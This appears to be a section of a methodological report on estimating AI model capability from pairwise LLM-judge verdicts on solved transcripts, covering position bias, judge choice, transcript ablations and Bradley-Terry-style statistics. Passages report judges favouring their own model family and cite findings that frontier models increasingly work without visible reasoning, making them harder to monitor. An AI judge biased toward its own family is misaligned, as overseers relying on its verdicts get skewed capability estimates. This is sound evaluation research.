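At temperature 0, the rate of disagreement fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreements to small numerical differences in how OpenAI runs the models. If the order still varied between trials, position bias would also cause such disagreements. Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

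### Why close pairs cause most of the trouble

Judges contradict themselves most when the two texts are close in quality. Feng and colleagues built an easy and a hard set of comparisons from 650 questions. Each question had six answers, written by six models of clearly different strength in the easy set and by a single model in the hard set. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used 200 school texts that teachers had rated for readability, and separated the quarter of pairs with the largest rating differences from the quarter with the smallest.

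The table shows how often verdicts differed when the order changed. The first three rows come from Feng and colleagues, who allowed ties, and the last two from Brocai and Becker.

| Judge | Clearly different texts | Close texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12% | 40% |
| Human annotators | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% | 43% |

The human figures are not quite comparable with the others, because different people judged the two orders and may simply have disagreed with each other. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is especially relevant because Hamada and colleagues chose it as their judge for maths and cybersecurity in late 2025.

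Brocai and Becker argue that these contradictions do less harm than one might expect from how many there are. In Bradley and Terry's model, an item that is stronger by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, so a win for the weaker one is not very surprising and should barely affect the ranking. With a gap of 3, the stronger item wins 95% of the time, so a win for the weaker one is much stronger evidence.

Their experiments support this. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the clearly different pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well (correlation 0.90), while consistency on the close pairs did not (0.25). With only 12 data points, the test could have missed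 a moderate relationship.

This reassurance applies best when the texts vary widely in quality. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more for ranking leading models of similar strength, which is often the aim after saturation. In Hamada and colleagues' fit to all the items in the early-2026 science round, about 40 of the 64 target–reference pairs differ by at most half a unit of θ. Even models far apart in strength may write very similar solutions to an easy question.

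### What swapping the order can fix

Showing each pair in both orders cancels an average preference for one position. Suppose a judge would choose the target 60% of the time if position had no effect, and coming first adds 15 percentage points to either model's chances. The target then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages to 60%.

Swapping the order of the transcripts doesn't restore the information that the judge ignored. Suppose a judge picks the first transcript on 40% of pairs regardless of content, and picks the stronger model 90% of the time on the rest. After swapping, the stronger model wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of verdicts. The bias no longer favours either model, but it makes them look closer in strength than they are. Comparisons between reference models can correct for this if the judge relies on position equally often when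 it reads the target model's transcripts.

Random noise also remains. With 100 items and a true win rate of 60%, one verdict per item gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. A second verdict on each item would reduce it to 3.5 points if the verdicts were independent, but the judge reads the same two transcripts both times, so the reduction is smaller.

Judging more items usually reduces noise better than asking the judge about the same item again. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict took 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. An evaluator who needs only an overall win rate doesn't have to settle every item this way. Spreading the same number of requests over new items averages out both the judge's noise and the differences between items, such as one model happening to write an unusually good solution.

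However, adding items cannot correct a judge's consistent preference for a certain style. In the early-2026 maths round, Hamada and colleagues' estimates became less accurate as they added items. They suggest that the extra verdicts reinforced a bias in the judge instead of averaging it out.

### Choosing the judge

Hamada and colleagues considered the three strongest reference models as candidate judges for each round. They treated each reference model in turn as if its capability were unknown, predicted that capability from the others, and chose the judge with the lowest average squared error. This leave-one-out test doesn't require knowing the target's true capability. It is also a better guide than a general ranking of judges, since Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another.

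The most capable candidate is not always the best judge. In the early-2026 science round, kimi-k2-thinking was the strongest reference but had the largest leave-one-out error of the three, and Hamada and colleagues used minimax-m2 instead. The quantum mechanics example therefore uses a different judge from their science estimates for that round.

The test is not very reliable with only seven or eight references, because a candidate can come out ahead by luck. For early-2024 maths, it selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over the more capable GPT-4, and the resulting squared error was 1.61, the same as the baseline's. The test also can't show how a judge will handle a target that writes differently from all the references.

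Hamada and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge mattered by repeating the late-2025 and early-2026 rounds with each of the three candidate judges. Changing the judge shifted the squared error for a domain and period by a median of 0.30. They consider this small compared with the median gap of 1.09 between pairwise judging and the baseline. The choice of judge therefore doesn't explain why pairwise judging beat the baseline.

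The 0.30 matters more to an evaluator who wants an accurate estimate for one model. The average squared error with the selected judges was 0.26, so adding 0.30 would raise the typical error from about half a unit of θ to about three quarters of a unit.

### Whether judges favour their own work

The judge is also a reference model, so some comparisons include its own transcripts. When Hamada and colleagues removed these comparisons, the results stayed essentially the same.

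That check doesn't cover a preference for related models. For early 2026, Hamada and colleagues used kimi-k2-thinking as the judge in maths, coding and cybersecurity, and two of the eight targets were its successors, kimi-k2.5 and kimi-k2.6. If the judge favoured its own family's style, those two would still have an advantage after the judge's own transcripts were removed.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a preference with *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents separate from the study of the same name by Sahoo and colleagues. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of transcripts, with one transcript from each model in every pair. The two judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each judge favoured its own family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. The imbalance was largest for how pleasant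 the agent was to work with, where each judge favoured its own family in all 11 disagreements. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5's work on average.

Questions about capability are less subjective than questions about pleasantness but more subjective than questions about correctness. If the judge and the target model come from the same developer, the evaluator should repeat the comparisons with a judge from another developer.

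### Using several judges

Hamada and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all three candidate judges. This made little difference in most rounds, but it helped in two maths rounds where the selected judge had done badly. The squared error fell from 1.61 to 0.58 for early 2024, and from 3.97 to 2.75 for early 2025. In both rounds the average beat the baseline and the selected judge did not. The early 2025 result is still poor, with a typical miss of about 1.7 units. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges.

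Feng and colleagues also found small gains from panels. A panel of three strong models contradicted itself on 24.5% of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A panel of weaker models did so on 40.0%, compared with 41.5% for its best member. When copies of one model debated the verdict, the rate on the hard pairs rose from 39% to 65% for a small Qwen model but fell from 65% to 52% for a larger one.

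When there is only one target, using all three candidate judges adds few comparisons. Eight references form 28 pairs, and all three candidates have to judge these before the evaluator can choose between them, which makes 84 comparisons of one model with another. The chosen judge then compares the target with each reference, bringing the total to 92. Having the other two judges do the same adds 16, or about 17%. This gives the evaluator some protection against a bad choice of judge, and a warning if the three estimates are far apart.

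### Comparing agents on one quality at a time

Podivilov and colleagues instead prompt the judge to compare two agents on a single quality, such as tool use or following instructions. A language model first reviews each transcript separately for that quality. The pairwise judge then receives both transcripts and both reviews, with instructions to rely mainly on the reviews and use the transcripts only to verify details. For each aspect it compares, the judge picks a winner or a tie, rates the size of the difference and cites evidence. It then gives the pair an overall score.

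The verdicts are easier to check than a short general explanation, and the fixed topic leaves the judge less room to change its criteria. Podivilov and colleagues also found little sign of position bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the part of the average score that depended on the order never exceeded 0.04. Since this is an average, individual verdicts could still have flipped in opposite directions.

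Relying on earlier reviews is a weakness when the goal is to estimate capability. A reviewer who sees one transcript at a time may miss the difference between two correct solutions, as the judge did when it gave both gpt-oss-20b and glm-5.2 a 6. The pairwise judge is told not to redo the reviews, so it is likely to miss whatever the reviewer missed.

The evaluator must also decide which qualities reflect capability. Pleasantness seems a poor choice, while avoiding unproductive loops and recovering from failed tool calls seem more relevant. The choice may matter less than it seems, because agents that did well on one quality usually did well on the others. Across 15 systems, the score for avoiding such pitfalls had a correlation of 0.99 with the overall quality index, which includes that score. Some agents may be stronger overall, or the reviewer's overall impression may have influenced every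 score.

One set of runs can be better than another by chance, even when the models are equally good. When Podivilov and colleagues compared two sets of runs by the same model, GLM-5.1, the judge preferred the end results of one set by 0.20 points in both orders. By comparison, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.37 points. Swapping the order cannot correct for this chance difference between runs.

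Podivilov and colleagues designed their prompt to explain differences between coding assistants and to catch faults in new versions, and it suits that purpose well. An evaluator can test whether it also works for comparing capability by running it and the general question on the same reference pairs and keeping the one with the lower leave-one-out error. Until someone does this, the general question is the safer choice, because Hamada and colleagues have tested it against performance on harder tasks.

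## Which parts of the transcript the judge should see

The judge can't always read the whole transcript. Some providers hide their models' reasoning, and a long agentic run may not fit into a single request. Hamada and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing parts of every transcript and rerunning the comparisons.

They did this for the 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, using a subset of 40 items, ten from each difficulty group. With complete transcripts, the squared error on this subset was 0.27 in science, 0.31 in maths, 0.18 in coding and 0.20 in cybersecurity. On the full sample of up to 100 items, the errors were 0.21, 0.42, 0.14 and 0.26 respectively. Changing the items alone can therefore shift the error by about 0.1, so small effects of removing text deserve little weight.

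### Removing one third at a time

Hamada and colleagues divided each transcript into thirds. They removed the same third from every transcript to test whether the judge needed it, and separately showed the judge only that third to test whether it was enough to beat the baseline.

No single third of the transcript was necessary in maths or coding. In cybersecurity, removing the last third added 0.43 to the squared error, and removing the middle third added 0.16. In science, removing the middle third added 0.19, but this result is less certain (p = 0.032). With 12 combinations of domain and third, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one result that strong even if no third matters.

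Hamada and colleagues call these increases small compared with the gap between the complete transcript and the baseline. That is fair for the middle third in cybersecurity, where the gap is 1.19. But in science the increase of 0.19 is half the gap of 0.38, and in cybersecurity removing the last third reduces the judge's advantage by more than a third.

A single third of the transcript was often enough to beat the baseline. In coding, each third beat it, with errors between 0.40 and 0.53 against the baseline's 2.14. In maths, the first third had an error of 0.46 and the last third 0.36, against 1.32. In science, only the middle third beat the baseline (0.30 against 0.65), and in cybersecurity, only the last third did (0.63 against 1.39).

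In cybersecurity, the first two thirds together also give an error of about 0.63, so the last third seems as useful to the judge as the rest of the run. This may be due to the tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Many agents probably start with similar routine exploration, and the attack that works comes near the end.

### Removing one channel at a time

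Hamada and colleagues also split the transcripts into three channels by type of content: reasoning, messages (including the final answer) and tool interactions (tool calls and their output). The table shows the squared error with and without two of these channels. The baseline doesn't use the transcripts, so its error stays the same whatever the judge reads.

| Domain | Complete transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool interactions | Baseline |
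|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools | 1.32 |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.39 |

Removing reasoning from the transcripts significantly raised the error in every domain except maths. The increase in maths had a p-value of 0.40, but with only 16 models the test could easily have missed a real effect. Removing messages made no significant difference in any domain.

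When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, it did worse than the baseline in science but still had a much lower error than the baseline in the other three domains. An evaluator who can't see the reasoning on short science questions might do better to assume that the target is an average reference model.

The amount of text in a channel doesn't explain these results. Reasoning makes up over 90% of the transcript in both science and maths. Removing it more than tripled the error in science, but in maths it left the judge with less than half the baseline's error. Tool interactions make up about half of the transcript in both agentic domains, yet removing them roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity and barely changed it in coding.

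A more likely explanation is that the remaining text sometimes contains the same evidence. A maths answer often repeats the main steps of the derivation, but the answer to a multiple-choice science question may be little more than a letter. A coding agent may describe in its reasoning what it ran and what went wrong, so the judge can follow the work without seeing the commands.

Hamada and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but their results for absolute scoring support the explanation for coding. When the judge rated coding transcripts one at a time, removing the tool interactions raised the error by 0.59. The tool interactions therefore probably contain evidence of capability, and a judge that compares two transcripts can find enough evidence elsewhere in them.

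### When providers hide the reasoning

The models evaluators most want to measure are often commercial ones with hidden reasoning. Hamada and colleagues tested six of them as coding targets: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. They withheld every model's reasoning from the judge, including that of the open-weight models. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six commercial models and on all eight open-weight targets from early 2026.

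The judge should not see any model's reasoning. If the references showed pages of reasoning and the target showed none, the verdict could depend on what each provider discloses. An evaluator should also remove any summary of the reasoning that a provider returns, since the references have nothing comparable. Hiding the reasoning doesn't make all models alike, since in maths it only about halved the judges' error on the first reasoning models.

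Six wins out of six would happen by luck once in 64 times if each result were an independent coin toss. The results aren't independent, because a single quirk of the judge or the references could affect all six targets the same way.

Beating the baseline is also easy when the target is a strong model. In the fit to all coding items, the late-2025 references average about 0.3, and the early-2026 open-weight targets range from 0.86 to 1.91. If a target's true capability is 1.5, any estimate between 0.3 and 2.7 beats the baseline. The judge could do that just by recognizing that the target is better than the average reference, so beating the baseline doesn't show that it could rank Claude Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

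Coding is a favourable domain for this test as well. When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, its error in coding was 29% of the baseline's, compared with 54% in cybersecurity and 145% in science. The six results are good evidence that hidden reasoning doesn't make the method useless for coding agents. They are weak evidence of how accurate an estimate for one commercial model would be, and they don't apply to science questions. Cybersecurity, where a wrong estimate could matter most for safety, still needs its own test.

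If a model's reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can hide the references' reasoning too. Models that no longer write their reasoning down are harder to deal with. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Visible reasoning may shrink first on saturated items, since these are easy for strong models. The judge would then lose evidence it relies on in three of the four domains.

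The judge could also start to favour the wrong model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models built on better base models can do more without written reasoning. If the strongest models write the least, a judge that rewards a written derivation will tend to prefer weaker ones. This risk is greater for science and maths than for agentic tasks, where a model still has to run commands to do the work.

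### What judges miss in agent runs

The removal tests measure which parts of a transcript the judge uses. A judge may also overlook evidence it is shown, and several studies from 2026 have looked for this in agent runs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges to choose between two runs of a tool-using agent on the same task. One run was sound, and the other had a fault that its length or formatting wouldn't reveal, such as a made-up fact attributed to a tool. The runs had between 2 and 64 turns. General language models and two kinds of reward model, which are trained to score outputs, all became much less accurate on long runs. Solved transcripts may be even harder to compare, because there may be no clear fault in either one.

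Long texts can also make position bias worse. Chen and colleagues found that on one set of long outputs, GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders for 55.6% of pairs. An evaluator should therefore measure the flip rate separately for long and short transcripts.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a desktop computer, sometimes for hundreds of steps. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was nearly as good as a human at telling whether a step completed a subgoal (94.3 against 97.6 on a 100-point measure of agreement). It was much worse at telling whether a step made progress (74.7 against 94.1) or whether the subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6).

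Both runs in a pair have completed the task, so the judge has to compare how they got there. Checking whether each step helped would be one of the most useful ways to do this, but it is also one of the things the judge does least well.

Judges may also confuse a long run with a good one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls this "trajectory-length bias" and proposes testing for it by adding redundant, repeated steps to a correct run and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version. The paper reports results only for ordinary text, where a small Qwen model preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

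There is some evidence that judges do not generally prefer longer transcripts. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared pairs of reasoning traces that averaged about 10,000 characters. It preferred the longer trace in 112 of the 247 pairs with a consensus verdict, or 45%. But the two sets of traces had similar average lengths, whereas an agent that gets stuck can produce a run several times as long as its rival's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5, among the best agents they tested, sometimes spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions despite completing every subgoal.

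A judge may flag most faulty runs without detecting their faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refunds correctly. A program then inserted one fault at a time, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and this reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

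The judge can't have detected any of them, because it read the same text for the correct runs. Its apparent success came entirely from how often it flagged correct runs. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it could distinguish correct runs from the others.

For some faults, the judge's instructions mattered as much as which parts of the transcript it saw. When the larger judge read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs whose replies were unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. When it read every step but was told to assess only the reply, it caught 6 of the 50 cases where the agent had called the wrong tool. Under the same instructions, it caught all 100 cases of more consequential errors, where the agent skipped an eligibility check or refunded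 the wrong amount.

The general question about capability doesn't tell the judge to check tool calls either. The judge may therefore have paid them little attention, which might be another reason why removing them made no difference in coding. Mohammadi tested only two small models, and stronger judges may miss fewer tool errors. Telling the judge to check each step might help, and the reference pairs can show whether it does.

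In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to prefer one of the two runs, but its explanation may list faults it would have found in any run. A good check is to insert a wrong tool call into a copy of a solved transcript and ask the judge to compare the copy with the original in both orders. KC's padding test works the same way. If the judge often prefers the damaged or padded copy, its explanations about tool use or thoroughness deserve little trust.

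### When a transcript is too long for the judge

Hamada and colleagues omitted any pair that exceeded the judge's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They don't say why they didn't truncate the transcripts instead, but there are good reasons not to. They tell the judge in the prompt that both transcripts reach the correct solution, which would be false of a truncated one. The judge might mistake the missing ending for a failure, and in cybersecurity the ending is the most informative part. Truncation also treats models unequally, because it shortens only the long runs.

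*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests truncating the longer response to 120% of the shorter one's length when judges favour long answers. This is a bad rule for solved agent runs, though it may work for ordinary answers. If one run has 10,000 tokens and the other 30,000, the rule cuts the second to 12,000. The judge never sees the last 60% of that run, which probably includes the solution.

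Omitting pairs can also bias the estimate. Suppose a target has solved 40 items, but 15 of its transcripts are too long for the judge. The estimate then rests on the 25 items with the shortest transcripts, which could make the target look more efficient than it is. Pairs can also be missing because the judgement failed. Chen and colleagues list a judge's safety behaviour among the causes of such failures, and a cybersecurity transcript full of attack code seems likely to trigger a refusal. The evaluator should count the missing pairs for each model and be wary of the estimate if the target is missing many more than the references.

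A judge with a larger context window avoids the problem, but there may be few to choose from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted the judge to read each desktop run, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in one request. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could do this. The others returned errors about the request size, the number of images or the context window.

If too many pairs are still missing, the evaluator can shorten the transcripts. The same cut should apply to every model and every transcript, including those that already fit. The removal tests suggest where to start:

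| Domain | Cut first | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tool interactions, about half of the text | Reasoning |
| Cybersecurity | The first third | The last third, with its reasoning and tool interactions |
| Maths | The middle third | The first and last thirds |
| Science | The first or last third | The middle third, with its reasoning |

The evaluator can remove messages in any domain, though in science and maths this shortens the transcript by less than a tenth. In coding, if the transcripts are still too long without tool interactions, the evaluator could also remove a third of what remains. This is riskier, because Hamada and colleagues tested each cut only on its own. In cybersecurity, shortening very long tool outputs while keeping the commands might be a reasonable compromise, but they removed the two together in their tests, so we can't tell which of them the judge needs.

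The evaluator can test a cut on the reference pairs that fit in the judge's context window in full, by comparing the leave-one-out error with and without the cut. If the cut clearly raises the error, it is better to omit the pairs that are too long to fit.

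## Turning verdicts into a capability estimate

The judge's comparisons show how often each model beat the others. A win rate alone doesn't show how far apart two models are in capability, because it also depends on how well the judge can distinguish them. Hamada and colleagues therefore measure the judge's ability on the reference models before estimating the target model's capability.

In an invented example, references A, B and C have capabilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Each pair of models has 40 solved items in common, and the judge reads each pair of transcripts in both orders, giving 80 verdicts per pair of models.

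### From wins to log odds

Win rates make poor measures of distance because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model that is one unit more capable than its opponent wins 72% of the verdicts. In the Bradley–Terry model, a second unit raises this by 15 percentage points and a third by only 8. The log odds, which are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, rise by the same amount each time. For a model that wins w of n verdicts, Hamada and colleagues calculate:

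log odds = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Adding one to both the win and loss counts keeps the log odds finite when a model wins every verdict. Winning 80 out of 80 then gives log(81), or 4.39, and winning 20 out of 20 gives log(21), or 3.04. The difference comes only from the number of verdicts, so winning them all shows that the target is well ahead but not how far.

Adding one to both the win and loss counts also pulls the log odds towards zero, especially in small samples. Winning 90 of 100 verdicts gives log odds of 2.11, but winning 9 of 10 gives only 1.61. A target that shares few solved items with the references can therefore look closer to them in capability than it is.

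### Measuring the judge's sensitivity

The next step is to compare the references with each other:

| Pair | Wins out of 80 | Log odds | Difference in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 55 | 0.77 | 0.8 |
| C against B | 54 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| C against A | 66 | 1.50 | 1.6 |

Hamada and colleagues assume that the log odds are proportional to the difference in capability:

log odds = k × (θ of the first model − θ of the second)

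The judge's sensitivity, k, is the slope of the line that best fits the reference pairs. The line should pass through zero, since two equally capable models should each win half the time. To ensure that it does, the evaluator enters each pair in both directions, so that B against A appears once as (0.8, 0.77) and once as (−0.8, −0.77). The slope is then the sum of the products of the two columns divided by the sum of the squared differences in capability:

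k = (0.8 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.71 + 1.6 × 1.50) / (0.8² + 0.8² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.93

If the evaluator entered each pair only once, fitted a line with an intercept and then dropped the intercept, the slope would be 0.95. The difference is small here because the three points lie almost exactly on a line, but it could be much larger with noisier data.

Hamada and colleagues fit k separately for each benchmark and exclude a benchmark if it has too few reference comparisons or if k is zero or negative. A negative k means the judge tended to pick the weaker model, so dividing by it would turn the target's wins into evidence of weakness. The rule doesn't exclude every useless benchmark, because even if a judge's verdicts had nothing to do with capability, k would still be positive about half the time by chance.

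### Placing the target

Each reference now gives its own estimate of the target's capability:

estimate = θ of the reference + log odds / k

| Reference | θ | Target's wins out of 80 | Log odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 63 | 1.27 | 2.16 |
| C | 1.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 2.13 |

Hamada and colleagues combine the estimates by weighting each one by k²/τ², where τ² is the residual variance of the reference pairs around the fitted line. An error of τ in the log odds becomes an error of τ/k in capability, and the weight is the inverse of that error's variance. A benchmark on which the judge is three times as sensitive as on another, with the same scatter, gets nine times the weight.

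The three reference pairs in the example are too few to estimate τ². Their residual variance around the line is only about 0.001, while random variation in 80 independent verdicts would alone produce at least 0.05. The example therefore sets τ² to 0.2, which gives each estimate a weight of 0.93²/0.2, or 4.34.

Hamada and colleagues then pull the result towards the references' mean capability. They treat that mean as one more estimate, with a weight of one divided by the variance of the references' capabilities. In the example the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.64, so the weight is 1.56:

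θ = (4.34 × (2.00 + 2.16 + 2.13) + 1.56 × 0.8) / (3 × 4.34 + 1.56) ≈ 1.96

Without this last step, called shrinkage, the estimate would be 2.10. Shrinkage limits the error from noisy verdicts. A target with no usable comparisons gets the reference mean, which is also the baseline's prediction. However, a new model is usually stronger than the average model from six months earlier, so shrinkage tends to make its estimate too low.

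Another weakness of the weights is that they ignore the number of verdicts. A comparison that the target wins by 50 to 30 counts as much as one it wins by 6 to 4 on the same benchmark, although the variance from chance alone is about 0.05 in the larger comparison and 0.34 in the smaller. If some pairs of models share far fewer solved items than others, the evaluator should give those comparisons less weight or leave them out.

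### How uncertain the estimate is

Hamada and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with the same leave-one-out test they use to choose the judge, predicting each reference's capability from the others. The typical error, s, is the square root of the average squared error.

In the example, with τ² still at 0.2, the procedure predicts 0.29 for A, 0.83 for B and 1.26 for C. The errors are 0.29, 0.03 and −0.34, so s is 0.26. Shrinkage has pulled A and C towards the middle. The error for C, the strongest reference, is worth examining separately because a new model is also likely to be at or beyond the top of the range.

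The predictive interval is centred on the target's estimate. Its width depends on s and a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of references. This distribution has wider tails than the normal curve because s is estimated from very few models. With three references, a 95% interval extends 4.30 × s on either side, so the target's capability is 1.96 ± 1.11, or 0.85 to 3.07. With eight references and the same s, the multiplier would fall to 2.36 and the interval would be ± 0.61.

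This interval can still be too narrow. The judge was chosen for having the lowest of three noisy error estimates, so that estimate is likely too low. The interval also assumes the target model comes from the same population as the reference models, which is doubtful for a new kind of model.

The same distribution helps to compare methods. In one case that Hamada and colleagues describe, pairwise judging and a method based on simple text features had similar squared errors on a target (0.12 and 0.14). Pairwise judging had the narrower distribution, so it gave a higher probability density to the correct value, and its log score improved on the baseline by about twice as much (0.39 against 0.19).

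### Verdicts that share a transcript

The weighted average treats the estimates from different references as independent, but they all depend on the same target transcripts. If the target happens to write an unusually good solution to one item, it may beat all eight references on that item in both orders, adding 16 wins from one solution.

Statisticians correct for this by grouping related observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does so for benchmarks with several questions about the same passage. On one reading benchmark, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

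If the errors of m estimates have an average correlation of ρ, the estimates together are worth m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, so by this formula the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges.

If the correlation between estimates from different references is 0.5, eight references provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.48, as in the example, their average has a standard error of 0.36. Assuming independence would give 0.17.

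So an error bar based on the weights alone would be much too small. The leave-one-out interval mostly avoids this problem, because each left-out reference also has a single set of transcripts that the judge compares with all the others. The prediction errors therefore include the luck shared across those comparisons.

The estimate itself is still affected, because the verdicts get too much weight relative to the reference mean. If the three estimates in the example have a correlation of 0.5, they should count as 1.5 independent estimates, and the result would be 1.85 instead of 1.96.

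An evaluator can use a bootstrap to measure how much the estimate depends on the choice of items. They draw items at random with replacement, keep every verdict on each drawn item, and repeat the whole calculation, including k. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but this estimate is complicated enough to justify it.

### Reusing the judge's sensitivity

Resampling items doesn't show whether a sensitivity measured on the references also applies to the target. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar problem with judges that mark answers as right or wrong. A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not be suitable for correcting its marks for another model. On biology questions, the judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and a comparison that assumed the same error rates for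 both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

Fiedler shows that the resulting bias grows as the judge gets worse. The same is true here because the procedure divides by k. If the judge's preference for the target's style adds 0.5 to the target's log odds in every comparison, the estimate rises by 0.5/k. This is 0.54 units with the example's k of 0.93 and 1.67 units with a k of 0.3. Adding references doesn't reduce the bias, since the same bonus appears in every comparison.

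### Bradley–Terry, win rate, Elo and TrueSkill

Evaluators often use other methods to combine verdicts, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. It uses the same relation between log odds and strength as Hamada and colleagues' method, but it estimates every AI model's strength from the verdicts, including the strengths of the reference models.

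When fitted to the wins and losses in the example, it estimates the strengths of A, B, C and the target as 0, 0.77, 1.52 and 2.03 in log odds. A straight line fitted to the three references converts the target's strength to a capability of 2.13, close to the 2.10 that Hamada and colleagues' procedure gives before shrinkage.

The win rate is the share of verdicts a model wins. It gives the same order as Bradley–Terry when all pairs meet equally often. Otherwise it penalises models that mostly met strong opponents, which can easily happen with solved transcripts because weak models share fewer solved items with the others.

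Elo, the rating system used in chess, updates ratings after each verdict. The winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. TrueSkill works similarly but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Both suit players whose strength changes over time. A fixed set of transcripts has no natural order, yet the final Elo ratings depend on the order in which the evaluator enters the verdicts.

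*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compares how well the four methods recover accuracy rankings on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

| Benchmark | Models | Bradley–Terry | Win rate | TrueSkill | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
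| GPQA-Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Bradley–Terry has the highest mean, but its lead over the win rate is tiny. Compared with the win rate, it puts two more of the 66 pairs in the right order on MMLU-Pro and one more of the 55 on SimpleQA, but one fewer of the 351 on GSM8K. Elo is more clearly behind, with 22 fewer pairs in the right order than Bradley–Terry on GSM8K.

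The amount of data probably matters more than the choice between reasonable methods. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models' results on four maths competitions. With 80 attempts per question, the methods' rankings had an average τ of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, and on each competition at least 19 methods reproduced it exactly. With one attempt per question, the best method reached only 0.78 to 0.86. These rankings came from right and wrong answers, so they don't show how the methods handle a judge's biases.

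### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough if the evaluator only wants to pick the best of several models or check that a new version improves on the old one. They don't need to know the references' capabilities, and Bradley–Terry is a sensible default.

Averaging verdicts is riskier when the size of a difference matters. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) examined judges that accept or reject a series of items. Average acceptance rates could reliably identify the best item, but they could give a biased comparison of two groups, even with more ratings, because acceptance rate doesn't rise linearly with quality. Li and Ding note that Chatbot Arena avoids this bias by fitting a Bradley–Terry model on the log-odds scale.

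Bradley–Terry strengths have no fixed zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding the same number to every model's strength leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. The strengths therefore show how models compare with each other, but not whether any of them is good.

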